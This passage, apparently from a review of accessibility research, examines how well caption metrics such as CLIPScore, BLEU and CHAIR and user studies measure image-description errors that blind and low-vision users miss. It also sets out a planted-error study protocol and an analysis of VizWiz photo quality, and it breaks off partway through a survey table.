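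The reference captions also limit what a score can measure. Vedantam and colleagues asked workers to describe what was going on in an image and to write what others would be likely to write. The workers' descriptions of photographs averaged 8.8 words. People following such instructions have little reason to copy out an expiry date, so a caption that includes one gets no credit for it.

### Comparing a caption with the image

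CLIPScore avoids the problem of references by using CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions from the web. CLIP turns an image into a list of 512 numbers, v, and a caption into another, c. Training makes the two lists similar when the image and the text belong together. The score is

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The cosine is rarely above 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 spreads the scores between 0 and 1. A cosine of 0.3 gives a score of 0.75.

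Hessel and colleagues found that CLIPScore had a rank correlation of 0.51 with one set of expert ratings, compared with 0.44 for CIDEr and 0.31 for BLEU, even though CLIPScore used no reference captions. In pairs of captions that differed by one noun phrase, it ranked the correct caption first 87.2% of the time. On news photographs, where the caption often names people and events that the picture alone doesn't identify, it agreed with human choices only 65% of the time, compared with 93% for METEOR.

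CLIPScore may miss a misread label because its standard version shrinks each image to 224 by 224 pixels. In a photograph 3,000 pixels high, digits 50 pixels tall would shrink to about four pixels, which may be too small to tell 200 from 800. CLIP also crops images to the center and cuts off text after 77 tokens (words or parts of words), so the score may ignore the end of a detailed description.

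### What blind and low-vision raters valued

In *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022) tested whether reference-free scores agree with blind and low-vision (BLV) people's ratings. They paired each of 18 images with three Wikipedia articles to vary its context. A photograph of a church, for example, appeared with the articles on building materials, roofs and the Christian cross. Crowdworkers wrote descriptions for people who could not see the images.

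Sixteen BLV participants, 15 of whom had no sight or almost none, then rated 68 of the descriptions within the articles. Each description got four BLV ratings. The questions covered the description's overall quality, how well the participant could imagine the image, whether the details were relevant, whether any were unnecessary, and how well the image fitted the article. Fifty-nine sighted participants also rated descriptions, before seeing the image and again afterward.

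BLV participants' overall ratings depended about equally on how well they could imagine the image and how relevant the details were, so the same description can be good in one article and poor in another. If a photograph shows a gazebo and a statue, a description of the gazebo suits an article on gazebos but is of little use in an article on sculpture. BLV participants also rated longer descriptions higher, and length alone accounted for about 15% of the variation in their overall ratings. Sighted participants did not prefer longer descriptions, though the two groups' ratings were otherwise significantly correlated.

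CLIPScore had almost no relation to either group's ratings. Kreiss and colleagues then tried a version that takes the article into account, scoring a description by its similarity to the article plus its similarity to whatever the image adds to the article.

| Raters | Correlation with CLIPScore | Correlation with the context version |
|---|---|---|
| BLV participants | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Sighted participants, before seeing the image | −0.01 | 0.24 |
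| Sighted participants, after seeing the image | 0.14 | 0.33 |

All three correlations improved. But with only 68 descriptions, a correlation must reach about 0.24 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, so the 0.20 for BLV participants could still be due to chance.

Ratings from sighted people who could see the image also correlated weakly with CLIPScore, so the difference between blind and sighted raters is not the main cause of the low correlations. Hessel and colleagues had found a rank correlation of 0.48 between CLIPScore and sighted experts' ratings of image descriptions on Twitter. Those descriptions included machine-generated ones and probably contained more outright mismatches, which CLIPScore detects well. When Kreiss and colleagues randomly assigned their descriptions to the wrong images, the average score fell from 0.73 to 0.43. CLIPScore can therefore show that a description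 belongs to an image, but it is little help in judging which of several fitting descriptions is more useful.

Blind and low-vision (BLV) participants could not compare the descriptions with the images, so they could have rated a false but vivid description highly. A metric that matched their ratings perfectly would still need a separate check for accuracy.

### Testing metrics with deliberate errors

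*ContextRef*, by Kreiss, Zelikman and colleagues, presents a larger test for reference-free metrics. It has 204 image descriptions from Wikipedia, each with its article text and an average of 3.8 ratings from sighted people. It also has ten checks of whether the score falls when the researchers make a description or its setting worse.

No metric passed all ten tests. The metrics that used a language model to estimate how likely a description was, given the image, all gave a higher score when the description was repeated. Versions of CLIPScore, which measure similarity, were better at detecting a description of the wrong image. The researchers then trained a context-aware version on both the altered descriptions and the human ratings. The table gives the share of held-out cases in which the score fell, as it should.

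| Change | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Description of a different image | 100% | 100% |
| Article text from a different image | 43.9% | 48.8% |
| Names or dates replaced | 76.2% | 81.0% |
| Colors, clothing or ages replaced | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Description repeated | 65.9% | 100% |

Training solved the repetition problem but hardly helped with context. The increase from 43.9% to 48.8% corresponds to two more descriptions out of about 41. The correlation with human ratings fell from 0.36 to 0.30. Even after training, the score did not fall in about one in five cases where a name or date was wrong, which is worrying for users who cannot check the output.

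In *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions*, Zur, Kreiss and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP to score descriptions above captions. They define a caption as text that adds information to an image the reader can see, and a description as text that replaces the image. The original CLIP scored the description higher for only 49.4% of images, no better than chance. Training on nearly 97,000 images with both kinds of text raised the correlation between CLIP's scores and BLV participants' overall ratings from 0.08 to between 0.20 and 0.29, depending on the method, on the same 68 descriptions that Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues had used. Researchers can also train metrics directly on BLV people's preferences.

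### Whether reference-based metrics favor sighted readers

Kapur and Kreiss (2024), in *Reference-Based Metrics Are Biased Against Blind and Low-Vision Users’ Image Description Preferences*, reused those 68 descriptions and scored each one against the other descriptions of the same image in the same article. They used six metrics: METEOR; four versions of BLEU, which compare word sequences with a maximum length of one, two, three or four words; and ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. All six had a higher correlation with sighted people's ratings than with BLV people's, and the correlations with sighted ratings were more often statistically significant.

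Description length is one possible reason. BLV participants preferred longer descriptions, but none of the six scores correlated significantly with length. BLEU penalizes short captions but gives no bonus for useful detail beyond the references. Context may matter too. When Kapur and Kreiss added references written for the same image in other articles, which gave them 250 comparisons, the correlations with BLV ratings mostly fell. The changes in correlations with sighted ratings were more mixed, and several versions of BLEU improved.

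The evidence for a bias is only suggestive. Kapur and Kreiss show the correlations in charts and report no test of whether the gap between the two groups could be due to chance. Each BLV average comes from only four ratings, and noise in those averages would lower the correlations even if the metrics favored neither group. The sighted averages probably include more ratings, because the researchers chose the 68 descriptions that sighted people rated most often. Length is also an uncertain explanation, since the sighted raters in ContextRef tended to rate longer descriptions higher (a correlation of 0.27).

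The studies by Kreiss, Kapur, Zur and their colleagues also share an author and one group of 16 BLV raters, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across three separate samples would be. Some evidence from elsewhere comes from a study of large vision-language models by An and colleagues, cited in *CANVAS* (Nagarajan, 2026), in which automatic metrics captured BLV participants' preferences only weakly.

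### Raters who can see the image

Researchers have long tested caption metrics against the opinions of sighted people who look at the image while judging the caption. Flickr8K-Expert, a set of ratings commonly used for this purpose, has a scale from 1 for a caption unrelated to the image to 4 for one without errors, so raters must see the image to use it. Even the Twitter descriptions in Hessel and colleagues' study, which were rated for their likely usefulness as alt text, were rated by sighted people. Hessel and colleagues acknowledge that sighted raters cannot directly assess how useful a description is to a blind or low-vision person.

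MacLeod and colleagues objected to this practice in 2017, and ContextRef provides data on its effect. For 25 of the images, at least one rater reported that the description might contain wrong information. Raters scored these descriptions lower than the others after seeing the image, but not before. One described a woman posing with her two sisters, all holding a sign. Its average rating fell by 2.3 points on a five-point scale once raters saw the image, apparently because the article showed the wrong picture.

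The same effect changes how good a metric looks. CLIPScore's correlation with overall ratings was 0.11 before raters saw the image and 0.28 afterward. When Kreiss and colleagues left out descriptions that raters had marked as possibly wrong, the difference shrank from 0.17 to 0.03. Much of CLIPScore's agreement with people who see the image thus comes from errors that a person without the image would not notice.

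Raters can judge a caption's accuracy better when they see the image. But their ratings then can't measure how well someone could picture the scene from the words alone, which is why Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues dropped that question once the image was visible. The ratings also don't measure whether a listener would have doubted an error in the caption. Hiding the image from sighted raters comes closer to a blind person's situation, though sighted people lack a blind person's experience with descriptions and methods of checking them.

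### Counting invented objects

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks et al., 2018) shows that ordinary caption scores can reward hallucinations, which are statements that the image does not support. In one example, a system wrote that a woman was talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but there was no bench. That caption got a CIDEr score of 0.87, while a correct caption that mentioned only the woman and the phone got 0.54.

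Their metric, CHAIR, counts such objects. A program finds the objects in a caption, using a list of synonyms so that "player" counts as a person, for instance. It then checks whether each object is among the image's labels or in its reference captions. There are two scores:

CHAIR_i = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_s = captions with an invented object / all captions

The bench caption mentions a person, a phone and a bench. One of the three is invented, so the caption's CHAIR_i is 1/3. Rohrbach and colleagues tested several systems on the standard test set, and 7.4% to 17.7% of captions mentioned an invented object, depending on the system.

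A higher CIDEr score does not guarantee fewer hallucinations. In a comparison of five systems before and after developers trained them to raise their CIDEr scores, invented objects became more common in three, stayed the same in one and became slightly less common in another. One system's CIDEr score rose from 107.6 to 117.2, on a scale that multiplies the original scores, but the share of its captions with an invented object also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%.

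CHAIR is still useful for this kind of comparison. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, applies it to detailed image descriptions from vision-language models. But as *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) points out, CHAIR only covers objects on a list the evaluator has chosen in advance. The original list has 80 everyday objects. It includes bottles but not pills, so "a bottle of ibuprofen 800 mg tablets" gets a perfect CHAIR score for a photo of any bottle. Wrong colors, positions and numbers don't count as errors either, as long as the object is there.

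CHAIR_s also makes long descriptions look worse. If each object mentioned has an independent 2% chance of being invented, about 10% of descriptions with five objects will contain a hallucination, compared with about 45% of descriptions with 30 objects. A developer could improve the score by shortening descriptions, although the BLV participants in Kreiss and colleagues' study preferred longer ones.

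Omitting information that the user needed does not affect a caption's CHAIR score. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) therefore also reports recall for the objects in the image, which prevents a system from scoring well by saying very little. But recall gives every listed object the same weight, and a caption that mentions a medicine bottle but leaves out the dose has full recall if the bottle is the only listed object in the picture.

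CHAIR doesn't measure how believable an invented object is. Rohrbach and colleagues found that most invented objects suited the scene, such as a surfboard on a beach or a sink in a kitchen. Systems that invented more objects also tended to choose ones that a language model could have predicted from the preceding words. A blind listener who relies on context to catch errors would have little reason to doubt such objects. A sink on a beach would be easier to catch, but it affects the score equally.

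### Caption metrics in use in 2026

The older metrics are still common. *A Systematic Survey on Image Description Techniques for STEM Domains* (2026) lists BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR, CIDEr and SPICE among the usual automatic scores, along with BERTScore, which compares words by meaning instead of spelling. *Sentinel2Cap* (2026), a set of captioned satellite images, and *Comparative study of adapting pre-trained models for driving behavior video captioning* (2026) both use BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE and CIDEr. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also includes CIDEr.

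Newer metrics mostly use larger models or are trained on human ratings. *Rigel* (2026) describes several, including Polos, DENEB and PAC-S++, which adapts CLIP to score captions. They do well on the standard tests, but most of those tests use short captions, unlike the detailed descriptions that current apps produce. The tests may also have faults. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) examines duplicated samples in the human ratings that researchers use to judge such metrics.

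*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) uses a large model to turn a description and a carefully written reference into lists of numbers, then measures how similar the lists are. These similarity scores agreed with human ratings better than BERTScore did. The method should give a high score when a description says "pills" and the reference says "tablets", but an evaluator would need to test whether the score falls much when only the dose changes.

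*CapProbe* (2026) argues that phrase matching is especially unsuitable for detailed captions, because two good ones may share few phrases. It also describes a move toward tests in which a language model reads only the caption and answers multiple-choice questions about the image. If a question asks for the dose, a caption that wrongly says "800 mg" leads to a wrong answer and one that omits the dose leads to no answer, so the test can catch both errors. It misses both if the evaluator didn't think to ask about the dose. Other evaluators have a model grade the caption directly, which introduces the grading model's own errors.

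## Measuring which errors users notice

To measure which errors users notice, the evaluator has to show the system's output to people who would use it and count the errors they accept. None of the detection and captioning scores described so far measures this.

### The undetected error rate

Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, and d the chance that the user notices a wrong one. The undetected error rate is the share of all outputs that end up as undetected errors:

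undetected error rate = e × (1 − d)

Suppose 10% of one app's answers are wrong and its users notice 80% of the errors. The undetected error rate is 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%. A second app gives wrong answers 5% of the time, but its users notice 30% of them, so its undetected error rate is 0.05 × 0.70 = 3.5%. The second app would have the lower undetected error rate only if users noticed more than 60% of its errors.

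People can check some answers more easily than others, so an evaluator has to measure d for a particular app, group of users and task.

A user who distrusts every answer will have a high d, but will also reject every correct answer. The evaluator therefore needs a second rate, r, the share of correct outputs that the user rejects. The table adds invented values of r to the comparison and shows the results over 1,000 answers.

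| | First app | Second app |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 50 |
| Wrong answers the user accepts | 20 | 35 |
| Correct answers | 900 | 950 |
| Share of correct answers the user rejects (r) | 20% | 2% |
| Correct answers the user rejects | 180 | 19 |
| All answers the user rejects | 260 | 34 |

After each rejection, the user has to find the answer some other way or do without it. The first app leaves 15 fewer undetected errors but causes 226 more rejections, so it is the better choice only if an undetected error is more than about 15 times as harmful as a rejection. That could easily be true for medicine labels, but probably not for shirt colors.

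The second rate also shows whether users can tell correct answers from errors. A person who flips a coin for each answer "notices" half of the errors but also rejects half of the correct answers. Subtracting r from d gives zero for the coin flipper and 100 percentage points for someone who judges every answer correctly.

### Explaining errors away

In a 2017 observation study, MacLeod and colleagues recorded how people came to accept plainly wrong captions, but did not measure d. Six blind Twitter users each thought aloud while going through 14 tweets. Six of the automatic captions were mostly accurate, four left out important information, and four were completely wrong. The researchers had warned participants that an algorithm wrote the captions and that some would be wrong. Captions also came with phrases such as "I am not really confident".

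One *New York Times* tweet asked why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people. The picture showed two copies of Michelangelo's David, one with an arm around the other, but the caption described a person holding a tennis racquet. One participant concluded that the picture showed a tennis player who might be gay. Another wondered what a racquet had to do with the story and thought the linked article might explain it.

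A tweet from Hillary Clinton said that some people might think "our best days are behind us". Its caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night, though the photograph showed Clinton walking onto a stage. One participant reconciled the tweet with the caption by imagining an older man on the skateboard. She had said she trusted the captions only 50% and never retweeted a photo without asking her daughter what was in it, but she said she "probably would have just retweeted" this one.

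The researchers did not ask which captions seemed wrong until after all 14 tweets, so participants may have had doubts that they did not mention. The captioning software is also long out of date, and current models rarely make errors this strange. However, users would have less to explain away in a more believable error, so better models do not remove the problem.

The skateboard case is a reason not to estimate d by asking people how carefully they check. Trust ratings collected during everyday use have a similar weakness, because an error that users never discover gives them no reason to lower the rating. In Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' diary study, participants gave only 26 of 446 completed entries one of the two lowest trust ratings, although the app got many follow-up questions wrong. The low ratings typically came when a participant had acted on a wrong answer or asked a sighted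 person straight away.

### Errors that people can and cannot feel

Hong and Kacorri measured both d and r. They interviewed 12 blind and low-vision people, three of them totally blind, and then gave them an error-finding task at home. Each participant received a phone with a recognition app and 15 grocery products, including Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, two flavors of LaCroix sparkling water, three kinds of chips, and jars of dill and oregano.

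Participants picked up a product, photographed it, heard a label, and told the experimenter whether they thought the label was right and how sure they were. If the app said "Don't know", they took another photograph. Each participant went through all 15 products twice, for a total of 30 trials. The table gives the average number of trials per person. A few trials are missing from the breakdown, so the numbers add up to slightly less than 30.

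| | Participant accepted the label | Participant rejected the label |
|---|---|---|
| Label was correct | 21.83 | 0.83 |
| Label was wrong | 3.67 | 3.17 |

On average, participants noticed 49% of the errors. They rejected only about 4% of the correct labels, so they were not guessing. Roughly 12% of all the labels they heard were undetected errors. (Readers of the paper should know that it calls these "false positives", because the participant wrongly judged the label correct. They are not false alarms in the sense used for detectors.)

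Participants tended to catch an error when the announced product would have felt different in the hand. One easily rejected a label that confused diced tomatoes with chicken broth, because broth is more liquid. Participants had trouble with products of the same shape, texture and weight, such as Coca-Cola and Diet Coke. One participant discovered an error only by comparing trials. The app had called both cans of LaCroix apricot, so one label had to be wrong.

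Participants' confidence was little help in finding the errors they missed. They were certain or very certain in 90% of the trials in which they accepted a correct label and 84% of those in which they accepted a wrong one. Eight of the 12 disagreed that errors were difficult to identify. One interviewee described the problem with such judgments by saying, "If it's wrong, I wouldn't know."

Participants did not notice more errors when they repeated the task. They noticed 51% in the first round and 46% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their average decision time fell from 6.8 to 4.2 seconds, and they were less certain. Some had heard two different labels for the same product and no longer knew which to believe. Practice is unlikely to help much if nobody tells users which labels were wrong.

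The 49% may be too high for everyday use, because participants knew the 15 possible products and had to judge every label. In the interviews, Hong and Kacorri asked participants about each app they used regularly. For nine of the 20 participant-app pairs, the participant reported never verifying the output. If a person stops to consider only 40% of an app's answers and catches half of the errors among those, d is 20%.

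It could also be too low for important tasks. Participants decided within seconds, which left no time to consult a second app or another person, as many would do before taking a pill. The result also depends on the mix of products, since the same people would probably have caught more errors with fewer look-alike cans in the set.

### Errors in long answers

A vision-language model may write a paragraph in which one number is wrong, so its answer can't be checked as a whole the way a product label can. Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, studied how people judge such answers. They took questions that blind and low vision (BLV) people had asked about their own photographs and collected answers from experienced human describers, GPT-4V and an early version of Gemini. Twenty BLV people and 20 sighted people then rated the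 answers.

BLV participants rated how likely each answer from GPT-4V, Gemini, or a human describer was to be correct. Their ratings averaged 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1 and were high for all three sources. Sighted participants who could see the photograph rated the answers' actual correctness. They rated Gemini significantly lower than GPT-4V or the human describers because its answers contained errors, but the BLV ratings did not reflect this difference.

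In interviews, blind and low-vision participants said that extensive detail made an answer seem more correct and that expressions of uncertainty made it seem less correct. GPT-4V's answers averaged 73 words, and more than half commented on image quality. Gemini's averaged 16 words, and only about one in 20 mentioned image quality. Participants therefore trusted Gemini's answers despite their brevity, while GPT-4V lost some trust by pointing out, often correctly, that a photograph was blurred.

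These ratings cannot be converted into a value for d. The average combines correct and wrong answers, and a user may still check an answer that seems likely to be right. The photographs were also other people's, so participants could not pick up the object or take another picture.

The study shows that sighted people are poor substitutes for BLV participants, even with the image hidden. BLV participants tended to find incorrect answers more plausible than sighted participants did, so an evaluator who recruits sighted people and hides the image will probably overestimate how many errors blind users notice.

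Asking users to look for errors does not solve the problem either. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, 15 BLV people had up to four minutes per image to point out unreliable claims. When given a single description, they flagged an average of 0.53 claims per image. Of the 24 claims they flagged, 13 were flagged for a lack of detail, a criterion that would not catch a detailed description that gives the wrong dose.

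### How people check, and what it costs

To measure d realistically, an evaluator has to allow the kinds of checking people do in daily life. Alharbi and colleagues identified four kinds in their interviews. The table adds the main drawbacks of each.

| Way of checking | What it costs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trying the app where little is at stake | Time spent on answers the user already knows | Unfamiliar objects, other languages, updated models |
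| Touch, sound and other senses | Usually a few seconds | Print, most colors, similar packages, distant objects |
| A second app, device or mode | Another scan and another answer to listen to; a second company may receive the image | Conflicting answers, or the same error twice |
| A sighted person | Waiting, asking a favor, loss of privacy | Nobody is available, or the material is too private to show |

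Users learn from low-risk trials which kinds of answer to doubt. One interviewee mostly used Be My AI when a mistake would not matter or when they already knew the right answer. Another advised beginners not to test an app on anything where a wrong answer could harm them. But experience with one kind of material may not carry over to another. Seeing AI could not read one interviewee's Korean text, and another interviewee took about six minutes to find the barcode on a product from a Mexican grocery, which the app then did not recognize. Experience also goes out of date. A participant in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* remembered Be My AI as very bad with numbers at first but much better later.

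Users can sometimes use touch to check details that seem purely visual. When Seeing AI identified a dress shirt as light blue, the shirt's owner was fairly sure from the material that it was the lavender one. This works only for someone who already knows the clothes, so it would not help in a shop.

A second tool can add a lot of work. One interviewee scanned letters from college with both Seeing AI and a portable scanner. Another got an error message from Seeing AI's document mode and switched to its mode for short texts. That mode could read the page, but it starts again from the top whenever the camera moves, which makes long texts tiring to read.

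Sighted help ranges from a quick question to a planned arrangement. One interviewee would ask what color their shirt was when a transport service for disabled people picked them up. Another needed to read the amount due on a utility bill without capturing the account number. Their father showed them where to point the camera, and because the layout was the same every month, they could then read the amount alone. They would have to ask for help again with a one-off document.

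Some people check an answer by safely acting on it. An interviewee who worked at a school used Be My AI to read the extension number on a work phone, so that family could call in an emergency. The interviewee then dialed the number to see whether the phone would ring, and reached the school counselor instead.

Noticing an error does not always lead to the right answer. Another interviewee asked Be My AI about the buttons on a grill and could tell that it had listed them in the wrong order. Seeing AI was no help because the buttons had symbols instead of text. The wrong order counts as a noticed error, but the user still could not find the setting. An evaluator should therefore record separately how often people end up with the correct answer.

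Like the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, the interviews cover only errors that people discovered, so they cannot show how often each method works.

### When two apps agree

Comparing two apps exposes an error only if the apps give different answers. Suppose each app is wrong on 5% of photographs. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of photographs, and often in different ways. But if the second app repeats 60% of the first one's errors, both will give the same wrong answer on 0.05 × 0.60 = 3% of photographs. A user who relies only on comparing the two can then notice at most 40% of the first app's errors. Agreement between the apps may also make the errors they share more convincing.

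Two apps may share some errors because they use the same model or closely related ones. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues write that Seeing AI and Be My AI both used models like GPT-4V, so a person who compared the two may have been consulting much the same system twice. Even unrelated models will have trouble with the same photograph if glare hides a digit or the label curves out of sight. Taking a new photograph from another angle may therefore be a better check than sending the old one to another app.

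Asking the same app again is weaker still. One of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees asked Be My AI whether the "hiking pole" in its description was really a white cane, and the app kept calling it a hiking pole. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* gives an example in which three models each described the same room three times. GPT-4o described the coffee table as having a marble top in all three descriptions, while Claude described it as having a glass top in all of its own. Presumably at least one of these two models made the same error three times.

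None of these studies measures how often different apps give the same wrong answer. An evaluator can measure this without recruiting anyone, by running the same test photographs through two apps. The important measure is how often the second app repeats the first app's wrong answers. The evaluator should also count how often the second app contradicts a correct answer from the first, because the conflict can lead the user to reject the correct answer.

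### Measuring detection with planted errors

Hong and Kacorri relied on the errors their recognizer made on its own, so some participants met far more errors than others. A good modern system may make too few errors in an hour for an evaluator to measure d. The evaluator can instead seed errors by using a test version of the app that returns prepared answers, some of which the evaluator knows to be wrong. The following protocol does this with real objects.

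1. **Collect real errors.** Run the system on photographs that BLV people have taken of the chosen objects, and save its wrong answers. Errors that the evaluator makes up may be easier or harder to notice than the system's own.
2. **Prepare a correct answer to match each wrong one.** The two should have the same length, tone and level of detail, and differ only in the error. With 20 objects, half of the participants hear wrong answers for objects 1 to 10 and correct ones for objects 11 to 20. The other half get the reverse. Both d and r then come from the same objects.
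3. **Add further correct answers.** If half of the answers are wrong, participants will soon become suspicious. Matching a real error rate of 5% would take 200 answers for every 10 errors, which is too many for one session, but the evaluator can spread them over a week or two of home use.
4. **Let participants check as they normally would.** They may handle the object, magnify the label, open another app or call someone. If they take a new photograph, the test app should respond as the real system would, so the evaluator needs saved answers for several photographs of each object.
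5. **Give participants something to do with the answer.** Asking "Is this correct?" after every answer prompts them to look for errors. It is better to have them sort products into boxes or set a timer, and to record whether they act on the answer, check it or discard it.
6. **Decide in advance how to count doubt.** Hong and Kacorri had seven trials in which participants could not tell whether the label was right, and counted them as very uncertain rejections. Counting them as acceptances would have lowered d or r.
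7. **Protect participants.** Use empty medicine packages and expired-looking labels on safe food, tell participants beforehand that some answers will be wrong, and go through every planted error with them at the end.

The evaluator should record the method and time of each check, and report d with and without help from sighted people. A value of 90% means something different if participants had to call a relative to notice most of the errors. Participants may also check more than they would at home, because they know someone is watching and have set the time aside. Short sessions are therefore more useful for comparing apps than for predicting how many errors a user will miss in a year.

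Planted errors supply d and r but not e, which has to come from a separate test of the unaltered system. Combining the two takes some care if users notice some kinds of error more easily than others. Suppose a system misreads a number in 2% of answers and names the wrong object in 3%, and users notice 20% of the wrong numbers and 90% of the wrong objects. The undetected error rate is

0.02 × 0.80 + 0.03 × 0.10 = 1.9%

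If the evaluator plants equal numbers of both kinds of error, participants will notice 55% of them overall. Multiplying the total error rate of 5% by the 45% they miss gives an unnoticed error rate of 2.25%, which is too high, so the calculation has to treat the two kinds separately.

It also shows why evaluators need to measure d again after an update. Suppose a new version names the wrong object in only 0.5% of answers but misreads numbers as often as before. The total error rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, but the undetected error rate only falls from 1.9% to 1.65%, because users would have caught most of the errors that disappeared. As a result, d drops from 62% to 34%. An evaluator who kept using the old value would report an undetected error rate of 0.95% instead of 1.65%.

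### How precise the result is

Suppose 12 people each receive 10 planted errors and together notice 60 of the 120. The estimate of d is 50%. If all 120 answers were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 120) ≈ 0.046

and the 95% confidence interval would extend about 9 percentage points either way, from 41% to 59%.

But 10 answers from one person are not independent. Someone who can make out large print may catch every wrong brand name, and someone who never questions the app may miss all 10 errors. In the extreme case, six people notice every error and six notice none. The total is still 60 out of 120, but each person's other nine answers are the same as the first, so the study has only 12 independent observations. The interval would then run from about 21% to 79%.

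Real groups fall somewhere in between. In Hong and Kacorri's study, the share of errors that each person noticed had a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. If the 12 people in the example differ as much, the standard error of the average is

0.32 / √12 ≈ 0.092

With 12 people, the 95% interval extends about 2.2 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 30% to 70%. The 120 answers give about as much precision as 29 independent ones. Hong and Kacorri's estimate of 49% has nearly the same interval, about 29% to 69%. "About half" is a fair summary of what their participants did, but the share among blind users in general could be one third or two thirds.

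An interval this wide can make it impossible to choose between two apps. If an app is wrong 5% of the time and d is somewhere from 30% to 70%, its undetected error rate is between 1.5% and 3.5%. The app could be better or worse than one with an undetected error rate of 2%.

Recruiting more people narrows the interval much more than giving each person more errors. With 48 people and 10 errors each, the interval would narrow to about 41% to 59%. Giving the original 12 people 40 errors each would produce just as many answers but barely narrow the interval, because the differences between people would remain. An evaluator comparing two apps should have the same people use both, on different objects. A person who checks everything will then raise d for both apps, and the evaluator can analyze the difference between the apps within each person.

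The planted errors are a sample too. If all 12 people receive the same 10 errors and three of those involve identical cans, the result depends heavily on those three errors. A statistical model that includes differences between errors as well as between people can account for this, but only if the study includes enough different errors to estimate how much they vary.

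## Choosing test images and defining an error

An evaluator who knows how many errors users notice still needs the system's error rate. That rate depends on which photographs are in the test and what counts as an error. A model that names nearly every product in clear photographs may fail on a quarter of photographs where the product is blurred, rotated or cut off.

### Photographs taken without seeing the screen

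Most large image sets come from websites such as Flickr, where sighted photographers chose which pictures to upload. Dataset makers then usually discarded the poor ones. A blind photographer can't check whether the label on a can is in the frame, whether the can is upside down or whether the room is dark. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023) notes that blind and low-vision users' photographs vary more in quality than sighted people's, with unusual framing, blur, rotation, obstructions, and too much or too little light.

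Researchers often get such photographs from VizWiz, a phone app described in 2010. Its users took a picture, could add a spoken question, and waited nearly two minutes for a reply from a remote sighted person. Several public datasets now use these pictures. One pairs about 31,000 of them with the users' questions. *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind* (Gurari, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes another, VizWiz-Captions, which has five captions for each of 39,181 pictures.

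Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020), in *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, had five crowdworkers mark the flaws in each of the same pictures, and counted a flaw if at least two workers chose it. Workers could also mark a picture as unrecognizable. The table shows how common each flaw was and how often pictures with it were unrecognizable. The last column's figures for blur and framing are calculated from the other published rates.

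| Flaw | Share of all pictures | Share of these that were unrecognizable |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the subject outside the frame | 55.6% | about 19% |
| Blur | 41.0% | about 26% |
| Rotation | 17.5% | 8.3% |
| Too dark | 5.6% | just over 40% |
| Too bright | 5.3% | just over 40% |
| Finger or other object in the way | 3.6% | just over 40% |

Overall, 14.8% of the pictures were unrecognizable. Rotation did the least damage, since a viewer can simply turn the picture.

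The subjects also differ from those in standard image sets. Gurari and colleagues found text in 63% of the VizWiz pictures. They also found that only 54.4% of the 3,000 most common words in the VizWiz captions were among the 3,000 most common in MSCOCO, a standard set of captioned web photographs. Captioning systems trained on MSCOCO had CIDEr scores of about 20 on the VizWiz pictures. After further training on VizWiz, the best one scored 61.

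Some evaluators add flaws to clear photographs artificially. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) adds blur, random noise, compression and reduced resolution because its two image sets contain too few poor photographs. This allows a controlled comparison, since evaluators can test a model on the same picture at several levels of blur. But none of these four operations reproduces framing errors, such as cutting off half of a brand name. Chiu and colleagues also tried five programs that rate image quality, some of them trained on artificially distorted pictures, and none could separate the recognizable VizWiz pictures from the unrecognizable ones.

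Many of the pictures in VizWiz probably come from older phone cameras, and some current apps help users aim the camera. The rates in the table may therefore be too high for a new phone, and they may not apply at all to smart glasses.

### How filtering raises a score

Workers who captioned the VizWiz pictures could click a button to report that quality issues were "too severe to recognize visual content". Gurari and colleagues left these replies out of both training and evaluation. All five workers clicked the button for 2.2% of the pictures, which left no captions to score against. When only some workers clicked it, the evaluation used only the captions of those who could make something out.

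The remaining pictures still varied greatly in difficulty. The best system's CIDEr score was 65.8 on pictures that every worker had captioned, 55.8 where one or two had given up, and 42.7 where three or four had.

An invented example shows how much filtering can change a result. Suppose 50 of 100 photographs are clear, 35 are flawed but readable, and 15 are unreadable. An app names the object correctly in 45 of the clear photographs, about 18 of the flawed ones, and none of the unreadable ones.

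| Photographs in the test | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 63 | 63% |
| Without the 15 unreadable ones | 63 of 85 | 74% |
| Only the 50 clear ones | 45 of 50 | 90% |

All three figures are accurate for the same app, but only the first measures how often users will get the answer from a photograph. An evaluator may have good reason to leave unreadable photographs out of an accuracy score, since no model could name the objects in them, but should then report how many were left out.

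Like the reference captions described earlier, the VizWiz captions are a weak ground truth for labels. The instructions were to summarize any text instead of copying all of it, so a worker who followed them could leave out the dose.

### Which errors users report

Garg, Tang and colleagues surveyed users before testing any model. *It's trained by non-disabled people* reports their March 2025 survey of 86 BLV people in the United States about how they use AI to identify packaged products. All respondents used a screen reader and at least one AI tool, and 84% had a bachelor's degree or higher, so they were probably more experienced with technology than most BLV people. The table shows how many would use AI without human help most or nearly all of the time.

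| Task | Respondents (of 86) |
|---|---|
| Reading a food label | 59 (69%) |
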